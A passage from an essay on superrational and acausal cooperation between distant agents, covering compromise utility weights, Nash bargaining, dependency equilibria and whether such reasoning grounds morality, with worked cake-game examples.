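If an updateless agent had to choose a policy before learning which of the three she would be, she would include Kim, because each of them gets $1 if all three press and share the proceeds equally, while leaving Kim out gives them an average of about 67 cents. Once Ida knows she is Ida, she loses $1 by following that policy. Oesterheld's warning against narrower rules therefore applies most strongly to an agent who doesn't know which side of the rule she would be on, or who sets that knowledge aside.

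## How to weigh the values of several agents

A player can use the rule for two agents to check whether it would gain more from a given exchange than it gives up. The donation game has only one exchange to check, because everyone faces the same choice. When agents differ in what they own and what they want, many exchanges would benefit them all, and they have to settle on one without talking.

Oesterheld uses a game about cake to show the difficulty. Three players reason alike and cannot communicate. Each knows what the others own and like, and can send them any part of her own cake. In the table, *s* and *v* are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake a player ends up with.

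| Player | Owns | Her utility | Utility if nobody sends anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | *s* + 2*v* | 3 |
| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4*s* + *v* | 3 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | *s* + *v* | 1 |

CDT players keep their own cakes, although player 2 has only the flavour she likes less and the others own all the strawberry. Oesterheld describes a division that is better for everyone, in which player 1 gets one strawberry cake and two vanilla, player 2 gets the other strawberry, and player 3 gets two vanilla, for utilities of 5, 4 and 2. Even this division could be improved. If player 1 swapped her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, she would gain 1 and player 3 would lose nothing. Infinitely many other divisions are also better than the players keeping their own cakes.

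A player who sends half a cake doesn't know what her choice is evidence for. The others might also send half a cake, send half of what they own, or give up as much utility as she did. Knowing that they share her decision procedure doesn't help much, because each of them applies it to a different situation.

### One utility function for everyone

Oesterheld thinks an EDT player can't calculate her best act directly in an unequal situation, because she has no good way to assign the conditional probabilities. He suggests that the players instead ask what they should jointly aim for, since that question is the same for all of them. Their answer is a compromise utility function, which each player maximises in place of her own. They can then choose alike even though player 1 will send strawberry and player 2 will send vanilla.

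A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 narrows down what this function can look like. Suppose the compromise ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, as the players do. Suppose also that whenever every player likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. Then the compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

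where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the players' utility functions and none of the weights has to be negative. (Harsanyi's own proof contained an error, but others have since published correct ones.)

The second condition is stronger than it may look. For example, two players might choose between a certain gain of 1 each and a coin toss that gives one of them 2 and the other nothing. Each player expects to gain 1 either way, so both are indifferent, and the compromise has to rank the two options equally. A weighted sum of the players' expected gains always does this. A compromise that multiplied the two gains in each outcome would score the certain option 1 and the coin toss 0, which breaks the condition.

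A weighted sum also suits agents who cannot coordinate. Oesterheld shows that if the players' payoffs are additive, the compromise is additive too. Each agent can then maximise it in her own part of the universe without working out what anyone else is doing.

But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. A player who gives her own utility function a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0 satisfies both conditions, because she never objects to an option that everyone likes at least as much as the alternative. The theorem is therefore compatible with complete selfishness, and the players need some other reason to choose one set of weights over another.

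### Extra weight for one's own values

An agent might be willing to compromise but still want to count her own values for more. Oesterheld argues that this wastes gains from trade. Suppose each of two agents can keep 10 units of utility or give the other 12. If each weights her own utility by 1.5, keeping scores 15 and giving scores 12, so both keep and end up with 10. With equal weights, both would give and end up with 12. Any such bias, however slight, would lead them to refuse some exchange that benefits both.

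Oesterheld was only moderately confident that biased weights always waste something, and had no general proof. Treutlein later proved it for a large class of cases, in which contributions add up separately and each agent can shift her effort smoothly from one goal to another. If two agents in such a case maximise different weighted sums, some other combination of acts would be better for everyone, because the agents are trading off the same goals at different rates. One agent can do a little more for the first goal and the other a little more for the second, so that both goals gain.

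This is a strong argument about what is best for the group, but a weaker one about what each member should do. An agent receives 12 instead of 10 only if the other agent gives when she does. In a large universe, if an agent's choice is six times as strongly correlated with the choices of like-minded agents as with everyone else's, she should act as if her own values had six times the weight. Oesterheld acknowledges that his arguments about compromise often assume perfect correlation. He could reply that agents' choices of weights are more closely correlated than their later decisions, but the case for impartial weights would then depend on that claim.

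### Equal weights and the problem of units

If the weights should be impartial, the obvious choice is to make them equal. Harsanyi supported this with a thought experiment about someone who must choose before she knows which of the people affected she will be. If she has an equal chance of being each of them, she would want to maximise the unweighted sum of their utilities.

In the cake game, maximizing the plain sum of the players' values means giving both strawberry cakes to player 2, who values them at 4 each, and all four vanilla cakes to player 1, who values them at 2 each. Players 1 and 2 get a value of 8 each. Player 3 gets nothing, although she would have had a value of 1 if she had kept her cake.

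The sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. A utility function represents how someone ranks prospects, and multiplying it by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged. Player 2's preferences could therefore also be written as 400*s* + 100*v*, but if the players add that function to the other two, player 2 gets all six cakes. The players need a common scale before they can meaningfully give their utility functions equal weight.

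One popular method is to set each player's worst possible outcome at 0 and her best at 1. This means dividing each cake player's values by what she would get from all six cakes, which is 10 for player 1, 12 for player 2 and 6 for player 3. A vanilla cake is then worth 0.2 to player 1 and about 0.17 to player 3, and player 2 still values strawberry most, so player 3 again gets nothing.

Oesterheld gives two other cases where someone would have no reason to accept this scale. In the first, a millionaire compromises with a beggar, spending half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and getting very little in return. In the second, two agents have equal resources. One cares most about a state of the world that is almost never attainable, so nearly everything he can get is close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other divides outcomes into good and bad, so her utility is always either 0 or 1. Most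 ordinary decisions will favour her, because they can easily move her utility from 0 to 1 but barely change his. Agents who know that the scale favours them will be keen to adopt it, but that is no evidence that the agents it harms will adopt it too.

Another method is to rescale the utility functions so that they all have the same variance, which measures how widely a player's utility varies across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld calls this promising. In a 2020 paper on comparing utilities, William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended the method and showed that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, it gives everyone equal voting power, meaning that each person's preferences are equally likely to change which option wins. Treutlein discusses their paper.

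Treutlein objects that equal influence doesn't ensure that everyone benefits. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to give player 2 three units, while player 2's only alternative to her current action would hurt them both. The two utility functions have the same variance, so the compromise requires player 1 to make the sacrifice, and she gets nothing back. No compromise could have made player 1 better off, so this is not quite a fair test. But the method can also fail in the cake game, where there are plenty of gains to share. If each cake is equally likely to go to any of the three players, the variances are 4, 8 and 4/3. After rescaling, a vanilla cake is worth 1 to player 1 and about 0.87 to player 3, while player 2 values strawberry most. Player 3 therefore once again loses her cake and gets nothing.

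### Equal gains, and why weights are not enough

Oesterheld prefers to choose weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. This guarantees that everyone has a reason to join. He admits that it is unclear how to measure the gain. The players could compare full compromise with no compromise, or what each should expect if she cooperates with what she should expect if she doesn't.

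The cake game has two flavours and three players. A weighted sum gives each flavour to the player with the highest weighted value for it, so unless there is a tie, at least one player gets nothing, whatever the weights. Oesterheld concludes that no weights reliably produce gains for everyone in this game.

Weights of 2, 1 and 4 produce two ties. A strawberry cake then counts for 2 if player 1 has it and 4 if either of the others does. A vanilla cake counts for 4 with player 1, 1 with player 2 and 4 with player 3. The weighted sum is as large as possible, at 6 × 4 = 24, whenever player 1 gets only vanilla, player 2 gets only strawberry and player 3 gets whatever is left. Without trade, the weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 3 + 4 × 1 = 13. If *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are the three players' gains, every division of this kind satisfies

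2*g*₁ + *g*₂ + 4*g*₃ = 11

The weights identify the divisions that waste nothing, but they don't determine how to share the gains among the players. If all three gain the same amount *g*, then 7*g* = 11, so each gains about 1.57. That result depends on the units used for each player's utility. If player 2's utility is written as 400*s* + 100*v*, an equal gain for her in the new units is worth only about 0.02 in the old ones. Oesterheld points out that a poor choice of scale does less harm here than in a plain sum of utilities, because everyone still gains something.

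He also suggests that gains should perhaps be proportional to what each set of values contributes to the compromise. Otherwise, an agent whose values are already well represented might gain nothing by joining. In the cake game, we can measure contributions by the number of cakes each player owns: 2, 3 and 1. Putting gains in that ratio into the equation gives gains of exactly 2, 3 and 1, so the players end up with utilities of 5, 6 and 2. Comparing the resources of civilisations that can do entirely different things would be much harder than counting cakes. Oesterheld mentions the Shapley value, a standard measure of each member's contribution to a group, as a possible model.

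Two players can therefore agree on the weights and still choose acts that don't fit together. Treutlein shows that this can't happen when contributions are separate and the boundary of what the group can achieve is curved, as it may be if each extra slice is worth less than the last. Each agent then has only one way to do her part. When the boundary has flat stretches, agents who aim at the same weighted sum may choose incompatible acts. They still maximize the sum, but some of them may end up worse off than without a compromise. Treutlein thinks this is unlikely in practice, because two agents' flat stretches would have to have exactly the same slope. The cake game suggests that this coincidence may be more common than he expects. When a strawberry cake moves from player 3 to player 2, one of them loses 1 and the other gains 4 no matter who sends it, so the slopes match automatically.

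### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein prefers to choose the division first and work out the weights afterwards. He treats the agents as if they were bargaining, even though they never exchange offers. His main candidate is John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

In the cake game, the players have to make *g*₁ × *g*₂ × *g*₃ as large as possible. The three terms in 2*g*₁ + *g*₂ + 4*g*₃ always add up to 11, and the product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each term should be 11/3. Player 1 gains 11/6, player 2 gains 11/3 and player 3 gains 11/12. Player 1 gets 29/12 vanilla cakes, player 2 gets 5/3 strawberry cakes, and player 3 gets the remaining 1/3 of a strawberry cake and 19/12 vanilla cakes.

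Changing the units of a player's utility doesn't change the solution. Multiplying player 2's utility by 100 multiplies the product for every possible division by 100, so the same division still has the largest product. The solution also gives everyone a gain whenever that is possible, leaves no gains unused, and doesn't depend on how the players are numbered. Treutlein adds a condition from the economist Terje Lensberg. If some players' results are held fixed and the other players renegotiate, those other players should reach the same result as before. In the cake game, once player 1's share is fixed, players 2 and 3 have 22/3 of the weighted gain left, and the largest product still gives them 11/3 each. Treutlein cites Lensberg's proof that only the Nash solution meets all these conditions.

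Treutlein thinks these properties could help distant agents settle on the same answer. The Nash solution would serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to notice it too. It is simple to state, and economists have reached it both from general principles and from models in which two sides take turns making offers. As further evidence, he reports that Google Scholar searches return more than ten times as many papers about it as about its main rival. He grants that Nash's fame and the order in which the two solutions were discovered may explain some of this difference. Even without those doubts, an idea's popularity among human economists is weak evidence that agents in other galaxies would favor it.

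The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the rival to the Nash solution, makes each player's gain proportional to the most that player could have gained. Treutlein objects to how it treats agents who share values. Suppose two of three players have the same goal, and the group has one extra unit of utility to divide between that goal and the third player's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution splits the unit in half, as if the pair were one player. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the players' gains, so it gives two-thirds to the pair's goal because their gain enters the product twice.

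Counting agents in this way becomes important when nobody knows exactly which agents exist. In Treutlein's full model, each civilisation has a type, which specifies its values and abilities. All civilisations start with the same probabilities for the types, and each then learns its own type. Treutlein follows John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in raising each type's gain to the power of its initial probability before multiplying the gains together, so splitting a type into two identical halves doesn't change the result.

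In one of Treutlein's examples, three-quarters of civilisations are expected to be of one type and a quarter of another, and each type faces diminishing returns on its own goals. Without a compromise, the types can expect utilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The Nash solution raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39. The common type gains slightly more in absolute terms, but the rare type's utility rises by more than half, while the common type's rises by less than a quarter. The model assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities, which Treutlein calls unrealistic, at least for humans.

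### Whether the others would follow

An agent benefits from following even a fair compromise only if she can expect others to follow it when she does. Treutlein studies this using dependency equilibrium, a concept the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 2003 to show how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational (Portakal and Windisch, 2024, *Dependency equilibria*).

In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own choice. According to *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025), players in a dependency equilibrium maximise their conditional expected payoff, as EDT agents would. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma are sure that they will choose alike, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

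Treutlein extends the concept to agents who are unsure of one another's values. He proves that any compromise that leaves everyone at least as well off as in a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. To see how the proof works in the cake game, suppose the players are almost certain that they will all carry out the Nash bargaining division, and believe that if any one of them does something else, the others will keep their cake. Player 1 then expects about 4.83 if she does her part and at most 3 if she doesn't, so she does her part, and so do the others.

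The same reasoning would support the equal-gains division, or even the first division that Oesterheld described, which wastes some of the gains. So the result shows that a compromise can be rational, but it does not help the players choose one. Dependency equilibria are generally plentiful. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that the Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points, whereas the solutions to the equations for dependency equilibria form a high-dimensional set. For three players with two options each, its formula gives four dimensions. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, quote Spohn's warning that calculating these equilibria seems to be "a messy business" and that he had no well-developed theory of them.

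The answer also depends on what a player believes about an act she doesn't expect to take. Spohn's definition avoids conditioning on an act with probability zero by considering beliefs that approach certainty. But the player can choose these beliefs quite freely, and she can't test them. Treutlein lists as an open question whether anyone can rigorously justify a belief such as "if I choose the Nash bargaining solution, others probably will too".

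*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the correlation a more definite source. It introduces an equilibrium concept and shows that dependency equilibria are a special case of it when the players have a correlation device, which sends them messages they can base their choices on. Civilisations that can never interact have no such device, so they would have to rely on the similarity of their reasoning.

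### Groups that would rather leave

A compromise can benefit everyone and still fail if some members would do better by themselves. The table shows what the cake players get under four of the proposals and whether any players could gain by leaving.

| Proposal | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Who could gain by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8 | 8 | 0 | Player 3 |
| Equal gains | 4.57 | 4.57 | 2.57 | Players 1 and 2 together |
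| Gains in proportion to cakes owned | 5 | 6 | 2 | Nobody |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.83 | 6.67 | 1.92 | Nobody |

Equal gains give too much to player 3, who brings only one cake. Players 1 and 2 could instead leave out player 3 and trade with each other. If player 2 took the pair's one strawberry cake and one of their four vanilla cakes, she would get 5, and player 1 would get 6 from the other three vanilla cakes.

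The Nash solution avoids this problem in the cake game, but Treutlein shows that it doesn't always do so. In one of his examples, each of three players gets 3 without a compromise. Players 1 and 2 can help player 3 a great deal, but she can do very little for them. Players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Nash solution gives them about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67, so they have a reason to leave her out. This happens because the product of gains depends on what the whole group can achieve, not on how much each player contributes.

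Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists when contributions add up separately, assuming that anyone thinking of leaving allows for the worst that the players left out might do to her while pursuing an efficient compromise among themselves or with others. She need not allow for the worst they could do out of spite. Without this assumption, there may be no stable compromise. Nobody has yet settled which stable compromise agents should choose when there are several.

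The stability of a compromise and the size of each agent's gain both depend on what happens without an agreement. Treutlein usually assumes that each agent would then promote her own values, but a ruthless bargainer might threaten to do something worse. In one of his games, both players get 3 if they act separately, and one of them can threaten an act that would lower her own payoff by 1 and the other player's by 6. If they apply the Nash solution with the threat as their starting point, the threatening player gets 4.75 and the other gets 2.5, less than the 3 from acting separately. Even this outcome is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter between agents who cannot communicate, since nobody actually makes one, but he leaves the choice of starting point open.

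### Choosing weights before the news

An agent's gains also depend on what she knows when she calculates them. Oesterheld illustrates this with two agents and a remote cake machine that makes only one flavour. Agent 1's utility is 2*s* + *v* and agent 2's is *s* + 2*v*. On the first day, neither knows which flavour the machine makes. On the second day, they find out, and each must press one of two buttons. The first button gives her one unit of cake, and the second sends 1.2 units to the other agent.

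If both flavours are equally likely, each agent can work out on the first day what to expect from three policies.

| Policy | Utility if the machine makes her favourite flavour | Utility if it makes the other flavour | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both send | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both maximise the equal-weight sum | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Under the equal-weight sum, all the cake goes to whoever likes the flavour more. She keeps her own unit and receives another 1.2, so she has 2.2 units, each worth 2 to her. Before the flavour is known, the agents' situations are identical, and this policy is the best of the three for both.

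On the second day, they learn that the machine makes vanilla. If agent 1 keeps to the policy, she gets nothing when she could have had 1, so she would now prefer to double the weight on her own utility. Vanilla would then count equally for both agents, so both would send, and agent 1 would get 1.2 and agent 2 2.4. Both would be better off than if they had kept their own cake, so the new weights look fair to anyone who starts thinking about the problem on the second day. But on the first day, agents who always revise their weights like this can expect only 1.8 instead of 2.2. Oesterheld concludes that they should fix the weights before they learn who is lucky and then stick to them, as updateless agents would.

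The better policy also needs less correlation. An agent who follows the equal-weight sum gives up 1 when she is unlucky and can receive 2.4 when she is lucky. By the rule for two agents, this is worthwhile if the strength of correlation is above 1/2.4, or about 0.42. If both agents always send, each gives up one unit to receive 1.2 of the same flavour, which is worthwhile only if the strength is above 0.83. The first threshold is lower because agents who fix their weights in advance help only where their help does the most good.

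Treutlein lets agents commit early, but only to a compromise that looks worthwhile by the beliefs they hold when they commit. The cake machine passes this test because each agent expects to gain 0.7 on the first day. Player 3 in the first cake game has no such reason to accept equal weights, because she already knows what everyone owns and likes. She would have one only if she set aside even the knowledge of which player she is. She would then have an equal chance of getting 8, 8 or 0, which looks much better than an equal chance of 3, 3 or 1.

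An agent who sets aside her identity has to compare player 1's utility with player 2's, so she has to solve the problem of units again. In the cake machine case, an agent waiting to learn the flavour only has to compare her own utility in two situations.

Oesterheld doubts that agents would often want to revise their weights once they had accounted for a few basic facts. An agent would need reliable knowledge of the choices that distant civilisations face, and of how those choices affect each set of values, to know that a compromise disadvantaged her across the whole universe. Losing out in her own region would not show this, since the same weights might favour her elsewhere.

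## Whether this reasoning gives moral reasons or only strategic ones

An agent who weighs everyone's values impartially, and keeps to those weights even when they turn out to favour someone else, behaves much as a moral person would. In chapter 7 of *Good and Real*, "Deriving Ought from Is", Gary Drescher argues that morality comes from this kind of reasoning. The derivation in his title would contradict the view, held by many philosophers since David Hume, that facts about how the world is can't settle how anyone ought to act.

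### Drescher's derivation

Drescher's 2009 talk, published as *Transcript*, starts with what a choice is. Even in a computer-generated world where everything is predetermined, an agent can work out that she would reach some fruit by moving one way and fall off a cliff by moving the other. Drescher thinks that choosing consists of working out what would be the case if one took each act, and then acting on one's preference. On this view, a choice is real even if its result was fixed in advance, just as a sum is.

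Drescher's next example is raising his right hand. Some possible states of the universe a billion years ago lead, by the laws of physics, to his hand being up now, and others don't. If he would like the actual past state to have been one that does, he only has to raise his hand. Raising it doesn't change or cause the past, but he can't raise it and still expect the past state to have been one of the others. Drescher concludes that it can make sense to act for the sake of something the act does not cause.

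Drescher therefore leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and would do so even if both boxes were transparent. In that version, the predictor puts the million in the large box only if she foresees that a player who saw it there would take that box alone. Drescher says a player who does see the million should still leave the $1,000, because if the player were to take both boxes, the million would not have been there.

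He then turns to a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Like Hofstadter, he thinks that two players who are both sure to find the correct answer will find the same one, so each should cooperate. Drescher extends this argument to cases where the person an agent helps is not the person who helps her, as in the donation circle, and to cases where she already knows that others have helped her, just as the player can already see the million. The advice now sounds like the Golden Rule, which says to treat others as one would like to be treated in similar situations.

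In *Good and Real* (2006), a review of Drescher's book of the same name, Clark praises Drescher for assuming only a physical world and machines that pursue goals, though he admits that he did not understand the central argument on a first reading. Another review, also called *Good and Real* (2009), accepts Drescher's conclusions but not his argument for them. Drescher relies on a "subjunctive" relation between an act and its goal, which is supposed to be weaker than causation and stronger than correlation. The reviewer can't see why this relation should count for more than a correlation unless it is causation, and would rather say that taking one box causes the money to be there.

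Drescher admitted in the talk that he had no precise theory of this relation. He also assumed perfectly rational players who know that the others are rational, and left open whether the argument works for anyone else. The rule for two agents partly answers this. In his dilemma, a player always gains $1 by defecting and $99 if the other cooperates, so a correlation strength just above 1/99 is enough. Ordinary favours rarely do so much good for so small a sacrifice, so they need a stronger correlation.

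The transparent boxes raise a bigger difficulty. People often already know how others have treated them when they face a moral demand. For example, someone who has just got her lost wallet back may find a stranger's. As with the postal clerk's tip, knowing this leads an EDT player to keep her $5, unless she is updateless or shares Drescher's view of the visible million. This part of the Golden Rule is therefore as open to dispute as paying Omega.

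### Kant's universal law

Kant's test allows people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws, so it rules out false promises. Suppose a person wants to borrow money on a promise she doesn't mean to keep. If everyone who needed money made such promises, nobody would believe them, and her plan could not work.

The superrational player in the donation game also imagines everyone doing as she does, and some of Hofstadter's friends noticed the similarity to Kant's test. Martin Gardner told him that to maximise his satisfaction he would cooperate and hope that others did the same, "by the Kantian imperative", but Gardner then defected. Oesterheld, citing Derek Parfit and R. M. Hare, mentions that some readers even treat Kant's test as a rule of thumb for reasoning about consequences in this way.

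But Kant's test depends on what would happen if everyone followed a principle, whether or not anyone else will, whereas a superrational player's decision depends on how much the others' choices vary with hers. If the correlation in the donation game is 0.05, giving brings her an expected $1.90 and costs her $5, so she keeps her money. Kant's test gives the same result whether the correlation is 0.05 or 1.

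Kant's and Drescher's arguments also differ in the kind of "ought" they support. Kant called moral requirements categorical because they bind people regardless of what they want. Drescher's agent ought to cooperate because cooperating serves her goals, as he said in the talk. In Kant's terms, that is a hypothetical imperative, like the advice to leave early if one wants to catch a train.

Both approaches also have to settle which description of an act to generalise, the problem that Dennis's exemption raised. Suppose someone likes to swim on Monday mornings because the beach is empty. If everyone did this, the beach would be full, so a crude version of Kant's test forbids a harmless habit. If she may narrow her principle by adding her name and the colour of her towel, the test permits almost anything. A Kantian has to say which description captures what she is really doing. A superrational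 swimmer can at least ask a factual question: how many people would come on Monday for the same reason if she did? If few would, she can go, but this makes what she ought to do depend on how many people happen to think like her.

The Golden Rule has a further problem when people want different things. A person who enjoys harsh criticism would follow it by criticising everyone harshly. Kowalik notes in *The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be* that the rule is often criticised for giving no practical guidance when people disagree about morality, though he thinks this supposed defect helps move people towards ideal agency. A compromise utility function avoids the problem by counting what the others want instead of what the agent would want in their place.

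### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Twenty years before Drescher's book, the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), without departing from causal reasoning. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for her given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. Others can see which disposition a person has, so they let constrained maximisers into ventures that they keep straightforward maximisers out of.

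Gauthier did not assume that people can read one another perfectly. He called them translucent, meaning that they can judge one another's dispositions better than by guesswork. Suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while her victim gets nothing. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. Against a random partner, a constrained maximiser can expect

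1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

while a straightforward maximiser can expect 1 + 2*rq*. Constraint therefore pays when

*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*

If half the population is constrained, constraint benefits those agents only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be fooled. If only a tenth is constrained, they must be more than 11 times as likely. If they can't tell constrained agents from unconstrained ones, *p* equals *q* and constraint never benefits them.

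Superrationality doesn't require agents to judge whether they can trust each other. A player's psychological twin in the next room has reason to cooperate even though she never sees the player's face or learns her reputation. But superrationality does require the agents to reason similarly, which Gauthier's theory does not. His constrained maximiser can cooperate with people who reason quite differently from her, provided that each can tell the other will keep her word.

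Gauthier also has to explain why a constrained maximiser should keep her word once the other party has done their share. He argues that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit had already argued that this doesn't follow, because it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, for instance to become immune to threats. Their disagreement is close to the dispute about Omega's $100, so Drescher's agent is no better off than Gauthier's on that point.

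### The donation game for sadists

Oesterheld's simplest objection to deriving morality from decision theory changes the prize in the donation game from money to time spent torturing a slave. Omega selects 20 pure sadists, who enjoy torturing others and nothing else, and who all reason alike about such games. If we simply turn the dollars into hours, each sadist gets 5 hours if they all keep and 38 if they all give. Superrationality therefore raises the total from 100 hours of torture to 760.

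The sadists reason exactly as Drescher's cooperators do, and they treat one another as they would like to be treated. But each of them morally ought to defect. Oesterheld allows that someone could combine a decision theory with the correct morality and call the result a "moral decision theory", but a sadist would have no reason to adopt it, because it would serve her goals less well.

A defender might reply that the slaves could be reasoners too. If they are, a sadist's decision about how to treat people in her power gives her some evidence about how a stronger agent would treat her, as it did for the leader of the advanced civilisation. That could give her a reason to stop. But it protects the slaves only if she thinks a stronger agent might exist and reason as she does, and slaves who don't reason this way get less protection or none.

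The objection also affects agents with decent goals. A compromise utility function gives some weight to the values of every correlated agent, and some of those agents may be sadists. The suffering-reducer would then have to count their enjoyment of torture in favour of torture, even if other agents' horror nearly always outweighed it, whereas many people think such enjoyment should count for nothing.

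### Helping for a return

Even when superrational agents do good, they may do it for the wrong reason. Oesterheld borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky about two philosophers. One recommends selfishness because she cares about everyone. She says that people who set out to improve society end up meddling and making everybody miserable, whereas a well-paid job probably pays well because it is useful to others. Her colleague recommends altruism but appeals only to self-interest, arguing that nice people do better in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and lead happier lives.

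One way to tell moral reasons from strategic ones is to check whether they still hold when the facts change. If the second philosopher learned that unkind people were happier, she would have to recommend unkindness. Similarly, the superrational giver keeps her money when the other 19 players mock her reasoning. Daniel Dennett, who cooperated in Hofstadter's game, had a different sort of reason. He said he would feel better spending $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting, and that could still be true if all the others were certain to defect.

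Oesterheld says he is an altruist who cares about others for their own sake, but that cooperation supports only helping others because it serves one's own goals. He therefore denies that Drescher has derived an "ought" from an "is". The argument starts from an "ought" the agent already accepts, such as looking after herself, and leads to unexpected advice. He compares her to an egoist in 16th-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because her neighbours punish anyone who doesn't. The egoist has in effect adopted a new set of goals, but nobody would say she has discovered the basis of morality.

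One possible reply is that a motive's origin doesn't determine its content. Oesterheld points out that people's concern for others evolved because it helped spread their genes, but is still genuine. He also imagines a planet that keeps producing near copies of its inhabitants, with more copies of those who do well in donation games. Agents who cooperate with their near copies would outbreed those who always defect, and the cooperators' descendants might come to love one another without calculating anything. This would explain how such creatures came to care, but it would give a creature who doesn't care no reason to start, unless caring happened to serve its existing goals.

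### Obligations that depend on correlation

Under superrationality, how much an agent should help others depends on facts that seem to have nothing to do with morality. Suppose an agent can pay $10 to spare a stranger a $1,000 loss. On the simplest version of the rule, she should do so if her correlation with whoever could do the same for her is above 0.01. If she then learns that this person makes decisions quite differently from her, her reason to help disappears, although the stranger still stands to lose $1,000. For an agent who relies on her correlation with distant civilisations, even discovering that the universe is small could have this effect.

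Oesterheld gives the example of Alice, a committed causal decision theorist who would defect against her own copy. Superrationality gives no reason to help her, young children or animals for their own sake. Yet he cares about Alice's welfare, and most people presumably do too. Whether she can suffer seems relevant to how others should treat her, unlike her opinion of Newcomb's problem.

Philosophers also disagree about how much these reasons matter in everyday life. Drescher suspects that people already take them into account without having a theory of them, and John Leslie finds a trace of them in voters who ask what would happen if everyone in their party stayed in bed. Oesterheld doubts that they matter much, because people mostly deal with one another repeatedly and so can reward kindness and punish cheating. He adds that if superrationality had mattered much among our ancestors, we should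 expect evolution to have made people better at it. Even a complete derivation of the Golden Rule would leave out more demanding ideals, such as loving one's neighbour as oneself and aiding the poor, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* distinguishes from the rule itself.

### Care and cooperation

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has written on AI and ethics, distinguishes caring about someone's welfare, as the carer understands it, from respecting her ability to pursue her own goals. The distinction weakens several of these objections. Care makes most sense towards those who are much less capable than oneself or can't decide for themselves. Respect, which includes honesty, fairness and keeping one's word, makes most sense between agents of similar ability. Ngo adds a third attitude, deference, for trustworthy agents who are much more capable. He thinks many disagreements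 in ethics come from treating these attitudes as alternatives when they complement one another.

On this view, Drescher has explained part of the morality of cooperation. CDT can support cooperation only in special circumstances, such as repeated games with no known last round, while FDT also supports it in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The sadists cooperate well but don't care about others at all, which is why their fairness to one another doesn't help the slaves. The view also makes it less surprising that helping someone to get something in return isn't the same as caring about them, since care belongs to the other half of morality.

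Alice is still a problem, however, because most people think they owe her honesty and fair dealing as well as kindness, and honesty and fair dealing are part of cooperation. If a superrational agent is sure that Alice's choices don't vary with its own, it must find some other reason to be honest with her, such as her ability to retaliate or the good opinion of third parties.

Ngo considers whether updatelessness could also lead an agent to care about others. An agent who chose a policy before knowing who she would be might want everyone to look after the helpless, in case she turned out to be one of them. He treats this only as an interesting pointer, partly because he doesn't know what it would mean to make a commitment "before" having any values. His compromise is to care about welfare, and to some extent about people's agency, for their own sake, and to treat cooperation mainly as a means.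 He notes that someone who valued cooperation for itself and also cooperated because it paid off would in a sense count it twice.

### Norms that many reasoners would accept

The mathematician Andrew Critch thinks distant agents would do better to ask which norms a very wide range of reasoners would endorse than to focus on one-to-one exchanges. He calls the result acausal normalcy, and thinks human moral philosophy has been roughly this kind of inquiry all along. His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or visiting their planet. He expects these to appeal much more widely than a norm such as copying each season's fashions.

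Critch uses a short theorem called Payor's Lemma to answer the worry that it is circular to support a norm because others would support it for the same reason. Let *x* be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm, and suppose the agents are disposed to make *x* true if they can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x*". They can easily turn any proof of *x* into a proof of that conditional, and their disposition then makes *x* true. So if *x* is provable, *x* is true. The agents can follow this reasoning themselves, and so prove the conditional. By their disposition again, *x* is true, and they all follow the norm without any of them having to simulate another agent simulating her.

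The proof removes the threat of an endless regress, but it works for any *x*. Agents with the right disposition towards a norm of painting rocks blue would all paint rocks blue. So the moral content has to come from Critch's claim about which norms reasoners would find agreeable, which he offers as a conjecture, leaving the detailed argument for later. He also leaves aside whether agents would value such norms for their own sake or as a means, and he doesn't think the norms are so compelling that everyone would automatically follow them.

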